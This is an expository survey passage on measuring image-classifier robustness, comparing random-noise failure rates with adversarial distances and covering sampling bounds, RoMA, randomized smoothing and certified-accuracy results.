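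Testing accuracy in noise is a useful check on claims of robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had made the network's gradients useless to attackers without moving errors further from the inputs. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have cast doubt on them. But a defence that fails this test may still work, because a network can become more resistant to small adversarial changes while becoming less accurate in noise.

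### Frequency, severity and the robustness margin

The adversarial distances of a whole test set still have to be summarised. Bastani and colleagues use two numbers that depend on a chosen distance ε:

adversarial frequency = share of images with an adversarial distance of at most ε

adversarial severity = average adversarial distance among those images

A lower severity value is worse because the vulnerable images are closer to an error. With ε = 20 brightness levels, a larger network for CIFAR-10 had a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of 2.82 levels. After retraining on adversarial examples from the paper's own method, these were 59.6% and 3.88 levels. The network was vulnerable on nearly as many images as before, but the errors were somewhat further away.

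Frequency and severity can also move in opposite directions. When Bastani and colleagues retrained LeNet with their own method, its frequency improved from 7.15% to 5.03%, but its severity value worsened from 12.4 to 11.7. Severity is hard to interpret without frequency because its value can fall even when no image has become more vulnerable. If the retraining pushed some errors from just inside the limit of 20 to just outside it, those images would drop out of the average and the closer ones would remain.

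In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues instead fix the share of vulnerable images and report the distance. With a permitted share of 5%, the robustness margin is the 5th percentile of the adversarial distances among correctly classified images.

The robustness margin is the closest adversarial counterpart of the error-preserving step. Both are distances at which failures reach a fixed share. For the margin, this is a share of the images that were classified correctly before they were moved, whereas an absolute tolerance for the error-preserving step is a share of the whole batch.

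Kielhöfer and colleagues computed the distances with a complete verifier for three MNIST networks and 1,000 test images. They searched distances from 0.001 to 0.4 in steps of 0.002, using the maximum-change norm. Because each distance takes a lot of computation, they also studied how many images are needed. One of their two methods sorts the distances and uses the binomial distribution to find a confidence interval for the percentile. For 200 images and a 5% margin, the 95% interval runs from the 5th shortest distance to the 17th.

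This method works badly with few images because every measured distance may be above the true 5th percentile. The chance of this is 60% with ten images and falls below 2.5% only with 72 or more.

The other method assumes that the logarithms of the distances follow a normal distribution. It needed about 100 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, while the sorting method needed at least 200. This reduction depends on the assumption holding for the shortest distances, which determine the margin. It worked well for these three networks, but Kielhöfer and colleagues acknowledge that it needs testing on more.

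### Whether both measures rank classifiers alike

If two classifiers have flat boundaries and the same spread of adversarial distances around their averages, the one with the longer adversarial distances also withstands more noise. The 2015 results for handwritten digits fit this pattern, with the cubic support vector machine the most robust on both measures and the linear one the least. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial distances were too similar to give a clear ranking.

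In Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, training with noise and adversarial training each increased, on average, both the amount of noise needed for 1% errors and the adversarial distance, compared with ordinary training. Noise training had the larger effect on the first measure and adversarial training on the second, so the choice of measure can decide which method looks better.

On MNIST, adversarial training even made a network less robust to noise than an ordinary one. The accuracies were:

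| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| The same noise, restricted to 100 dimensions | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random smooth distortions | 89.5% | 93.2% |

If the tolerance for endpoint error is 5 percentage points, the ordinary network passes at σ = 0.3 and the adversarially trained one fails, even though the latter is more robust to small changes measured in the maximum-change norm. Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding, in which a network treats pixel values as either dark or bright. Thresholding cancels small changes to every pixel, but Gaussian noise pushes some pixels across the threshold.

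The third row of the table again shows how much the choice of random directions matters. Ford and colleagues restricted the noise to the 100 dimensions in which the images vary most, which cut its typical length from 8.4 to 3.0. The restricted noise reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by 36 points, while the full noise reduced it by only 2. The adversarially trained network did worse on both kinds of noise, so its lower ranking does not depend on which one is used.

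Paired random and adversarial distances seem to be scarce for recent architectures, particularly vision transformers. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) tests a vision transformer and convolutional networks trained with injected noise, but measures performance at set attack strengths rather than distances. More injected noise tended to help against adversarial attacks, while lower levels usually worked best for naturalistic changes to the images. Combining noise injection with Gaussian noise on the training images protected better against attacks than either did alone, especially when the attacks were strong.

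*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) includes random changes to hue, saturation, contrast and brightness in its comparison of models. These changes follow a few fixed patterns across the whole image, so the results cannot substitute for measurements along random directions in pixel space.

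## What sampling random perturbations can guarantee

Random sampling can put a firm upper limit on how often a classifier fails under the perturbations sampled. It cannot rule out failures too rare to appear in a sample, which are the ones an attacker looks for. Randomized smoothing uses random noise to provide a guarantee against attackers, but the guarantee applies only to a new classifier built from the original one.

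### What a sample without failures proves

Suppose someone moves an image by a fixed length in n independent random directions, and the classifier gets every copy right. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a classifier makes no errors on n random perturbations, its error rate under that distribution is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 1,000 draws, the limit is 0.3%. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9. At 95% confidence, one failure in 1,000 draws raises the limit to 0.47%, and five raise it to 1.05%. The calculation works for any classifier and any distribution of perturbations, provided the draws are independent and come from that distribution.

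The limit applies to only one image if all 1,000 draws move that image in different directions. If each draw also uses a new image, the limit applies to the average over all images, so 0.3% of them could still fail in every direction.

The error-preserving step has a similar limit. Suppose a classifier starts with no errors on a batch of 250 images and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, which allows 12 failures. With 95% confidence, the true error at the reported step is at most 7.7%. This holds even though the search determines the step length, because to report too long a step, the search must first pass the shortest tested length at which the true error exceeds 7.7%, and the chance of that is at most 5%. With 10,000 images and one direction each, the limit falls to about 5.4%.

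### A boundary that no sample will find

If an image has 3,072 values and lies 0.2 from a flat decision boundary, a random perturbation of length 1 has a probability below 10⁻²⁸ of crossing it. A computer that tested a billion perturbations per second would need more than a trillion years, on average, to find one failure. An attacker who knows the shortest direction to the boundary needs a perturbation of length 0.2.

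If 1,000 random perturbations caused no errors, that would correctly bound the failure rate at 0.3%, and a billion without errors would bound it at three in a billion. But the results would look the same whether the boundary were 0.5 away or did not exist. Longer perturbations are more informative, since 5% of them cross this boundary at length 6.7. Estimating the adversarial distance from that rate requires an assumption about the boundary's shape, as in the formula of Ford and colleagues.

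### Regions with a bounded share of errors

One response is to ask for less. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *𝜀-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, accept a region around an image even if it contains some errors. A classifier is ε-weakened robust within distance r of an image if

share of points within distance r that get the correct label > 1 − ε

Huang and colleagues prove that deciding exactly whether the share of errors in a region is acceptably small is PP-complete. PP is a class of problems that ask whether most of a vast number of possibilities have some property, and its hardest problems are at least as hard as NP-complete problems. Huang and colleagues therefore sample points uniformly from the region and apply a statistical test. They find the largest acceptable radius by binary search, which assumes that the share of errors grows with the radius. They think this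 is usually true but have not proved it.

One experiment applied the sampling test to a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, measuring each perturbation by its largest change to any pixel value, in brightness levels out of 255. A formal verifier could mostly prove regions free of errors only for radii below 2 levels. With an allowed failure rate of ε = 0.1%, 70% of regions passed the sampling test at a radius of 18.49 levels. Geometry alone would produce a gap like this. If the decision boundary is flat and the weights point in a random direction, a failure rate of 0.1% at 18.49 levels puts the nearest error about 0.75 levels away.

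The weaker definition can also describe regions around misclassified images. For about 4% of the CIFAR-10 images that the network RegNetX misclassified, the network gave the correct label to more than 99% of the points within 52.86 levels of the image. Users can also count harmless confusions as correct. For one picture of a car, accepting "truck" as well as "car" raised the radius for ε = 0.1% from 26 to 42 levels.

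The test published by Huang and colleagues mistakenly uses the variance of a single draw, ε(1 − ε), instead of its square root, the standard deviation. They intended a 0.1% chance of wrongly accepting a region. For ε = 0.1%, their formulas call for 8,991 draws and accept up to eight failures. A region with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% produces nine failures on average, so the test accepts it about 46% of the time. A correct test with that many draws would have to reject a region after a single failure. The results still hold with a looser limit, because eight failures in 8,991 draws imply a failure rate below about 0.24% at the intended confidence.

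### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, consider much rarer failures, citing an aviation standard that limits the probability of certain failures to 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. Showing that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per image would take 3 billion draws without a failure. If a system classified ten images a second and any error could cause such a failure, the permitted rate per image would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

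RoMA tries to avoid such large samples by fitting a curve to a small one:

1. Perturb an image about 1,000 times and record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong class.
2. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution.
3. If they do not, apply a Box-Cox transformation, which raises the scores to a power chosen to make them look as normal as possible, and test again. If the second test also fails, give no result.
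4. Use the fitted normal distribution to calculate how often a wrong class would get more than 60% confidence.

The scores are rarely normal before they are transformed. With a VGG16 network, they passed the normality test for only 1,282 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, although about 85% of normal samples should pass at the threshold Levy and Katz chose. When the method could transform the scores, it produced a result in 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. The transformed scores therefore look roughly normal, as far as 1,000 draws can show.

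A sample of 1,000 perturbations is too small to detect rare failures reliably. It typically reaches about three standard deviations from the mean, while a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations out. Suppose one perturbation in 10,000 makes the network confidently wrong, while the rest give normally distributed scores with the 60% threshold six standard deviations above their mean. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of the harmful perturbations, in which case RoMA would report a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ when the true rate was 10⁻⁴.

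The curve is unnecessary where failures are common. Levy and Katz report average failure rates from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats under perturbations of up to 0.04 per pixel value. With about 1,000 images per class and 1,000 draws for each image, they could have measured these rates by counting failures.

The 60% threshold also makes the score hard to compare with an error rate. In Levy and Katz's first example, the highest wrong-class confidence averages 0.499, so the network misclassifies about half or more of the perturbed copies. RoMA still gives the image a robustness score of 95.91%, because it counts a wrong answer below 60% confidence as harmless. Levy and Katz argue that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is that low, which is fair if the system does so.

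### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, change the classifier instead of the definition of robustness. They build a new classifier from any base classifier. To classify an image, the new classifier makes many copies of it, adds separate Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the base classifier on all of them and returns the most common class.

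Let p_A be a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and p_B an upper limit on the probability of any other class. No perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the winner. In practice Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the certified radius to σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.25 and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image get the same label. Then, with 99.9% confidence, p_A is at least 98.9%. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29 ≈ 0.57, while the noise has a length of about 14.

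The proof starts from the fact that when an attacker moves the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all base classifiers that give the winning class a share p_A of the original cloud, that share falls most after a move of length s if the classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. The share is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ), which stays above one half until s reaches R. Ford and colleagues had to assume a flat boundary, but here it is the worst case, so the theorem holds for any base classifier. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

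This method easily detects the boundary at distance 0.2, which no random perturbation of length 1 would ever cross. With σ = 0.25, about 21% of the noisy copies cross it, so the formula gives 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.79), or 0.2, which is the true distance. With a finite sample, the certified radius is slightly smaller, typically about 0.17 for 1,000 copies and just under 0.20 for 100,000.

Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. If all n copies get the same label, the lower limit on p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. For σ = 0.25 this gives:

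| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on p_A | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 1.09 |

### Why the certificate covers only the vote

Suppose the base network makes errors inside a ball of radius 0.01 beside an image. Noisy copies of the image almost never land in the ball, so the vote over them is unaffected and the certified radius may well be 0.57. An attacker who can send images directly to the base network needs a perturbation of only about 0.01 to cause an error. The same attack fails against the vote because the noisy copies of the attacked image spread far beyond the ball.

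To benefit from the certificate, a user has to use the vote for actual predictions. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image for a vote with 100 copies, and 110 seconds to certify a radius with 100,000. The vote also abstains when it is too close to call, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. To reduce the computation needed for certification, *RRISE* (2026) replaces the thousands of noisy evaluations with one pass through a second model that estimates the radius, and reports nearly the same certified accuracy.

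Changes to the voting procedure can invalidate the formula. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines systems that discard some noisy copies, such as those with low confidence, before counting. If a system discards nine out of ten copies and one label gets 90% of the rest, that label has only 9% of all the copies, and the theorem applies to the 9%. In one of the paper's examples, putting the share of surviving votes into the formula gives a radius of 0.19, although the decision changes at 0.10. Calculating both shares from all the copies, including the discarded ones, gives exactly 0.10. The ordinary formula remains valid if the retained copies form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

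### Certified accuracy since 2019

Base classifiers need to recognise very noisy images, which ordinary training does not prepare them to do. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. A later method first cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested that method on ImageNet and added a second vote that chooses the noise level for each image. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

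| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing in 2019, best σ for each radius | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Diffusion model, σ = 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Diffusion model, σ = 1.0 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Noise level chosen per image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The 0% arises because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each image, which can certify a radius of at most 3.2σ, or 1.6 for σ = 0.5. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify. Choosing the noise level separately for each image avoids the 0% but lowers certified accuracy somewhat at shorter radii. The certified radius is then the shorter of two radii, one within which the label stays the same and one within which the choice of noise level does. On CIFAR-10, certifying an image took about 23 seconds, compared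 with 14 for ordinary smoothing.

The main alternative needs no sampling. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents a network whose output can never change by more than its input does. The gap between its two highest scores therefore gives a certified radius that always holds for the network itself, whereas smoothing at 99.9% confidence could produce an average of up to ten false certificates per 10,000 images. But LipNeXt's certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.0 is 22.4%, less than half the best smoothing result in the table.

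### Probabilistic robustness and adversarial robustness

Researchers who study failure rates under random perturbations increasingly use the term probabilistic robustness for the probability that a prediction stays correct under perturbations drawn from a chosen distribution. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents it as a compromise between ordinary training, which can leave classifiers brittle, and adversarial training, which can make them less accurate.

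Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods on 229 models, measuring both kinds of robustness. These are some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per pixel value and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks:

| Training | Accuracy without perturbation | Correct under noise of 0.03 | Correct under noise of 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
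|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

The ordinary network withstands 97.6% of the smaller random perturbations and none of the attacks. Noise training improves only the result for random perturbations, while adversarial training improves both. PRBench therefore suggests that there may be little practical need for separate methods to train probabilistic robustness.

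However, the two noise columns count only images that each network classified correctly without noise, which favours less accurate networks. Multiplying each figure by the network's accuracy without noise gives approximately the share of all images that stay correct. At 0.03, this is 93% for the ordinary network and 84% for the adversarially trained one, so the ranking reverses. At 0.12, it is 45% for the ordinary network and 80% for the adversarially trained one, so in this comparison adversarial training is the better choice for heavy noise but not for light noise.

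One method from the benchmark focuses training on the worst of several random perturbations. Its network was 33% accurate under the PGD attack but 0% accurate under another attack. Each training round also took about twice as long as in ordinary adversarial training, although *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* says training of this general kind should take considerably less computation.

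Newer methods can improve robustness to random perturbations at the expense of robustness to adversarial attacks. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) trains on adversarial examples but gives less weight to the most extreme ones. Its ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 scored 80.6% under random perturbations at the largest scale tested, compared with 78.3% for MART, an established form of adversarial training. Under the PGD attack, however, it scored 32.5% to MART's 51.3%.

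### Accidents and attackers

Levy and Katz argue that widely used systems, such as those in aerospace, will meet accidental disturbances more often than deliberate attacks. They mention scratched lenses and communication faults, and compare their approach to the certification of jet engines, which relies on measured failure rates. But accidents rarely resemble independent noise in every pixel. A scratch or a raindrop changes neighbouring pixels together, so a low failure rate under uniform noise is no evidence about raindrops. Testers can sample realistic disturbances instead, because the 3/n rule applies equally to independent photographs taken through a wet lens.

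Random tests can also be run using only a classifier's predictions, so they work on commercial systems with secret weights and on networks too large for formal verification. But keeping the weights secret gives little protection against attackers, who can also search for the decision boundary using predictions alone.

Sampling is also fast. Huang and colleagues' test took 3.3 seconds on average for a ResNet-18 with ε = 0.1%, while the formal verifier took about 50 minutes. They acknowledge that the verifier solves a different and much harder problem. This speed advantage also shrinks as the required failure rate falls, because a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many samples.

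The main objection is that an adversary does not choose perturbations at random. Huang and colleagues reply that requiring regions with no errors at all is too strict for many applications, partly because training for it tends to reduce accuracy. In the PRBench example, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 11 points. That is a good reason to forgo adversarial robustness where nobody gains from fooling the classifier, as in an app that sorts holiday photos, but not where somebody does, as in a system that reads cheques. A failure with a probability of 10⁻²⁸ will almost certainly never happen by accident, but an attacker who finds the perturbation once can use it on the same image every time.
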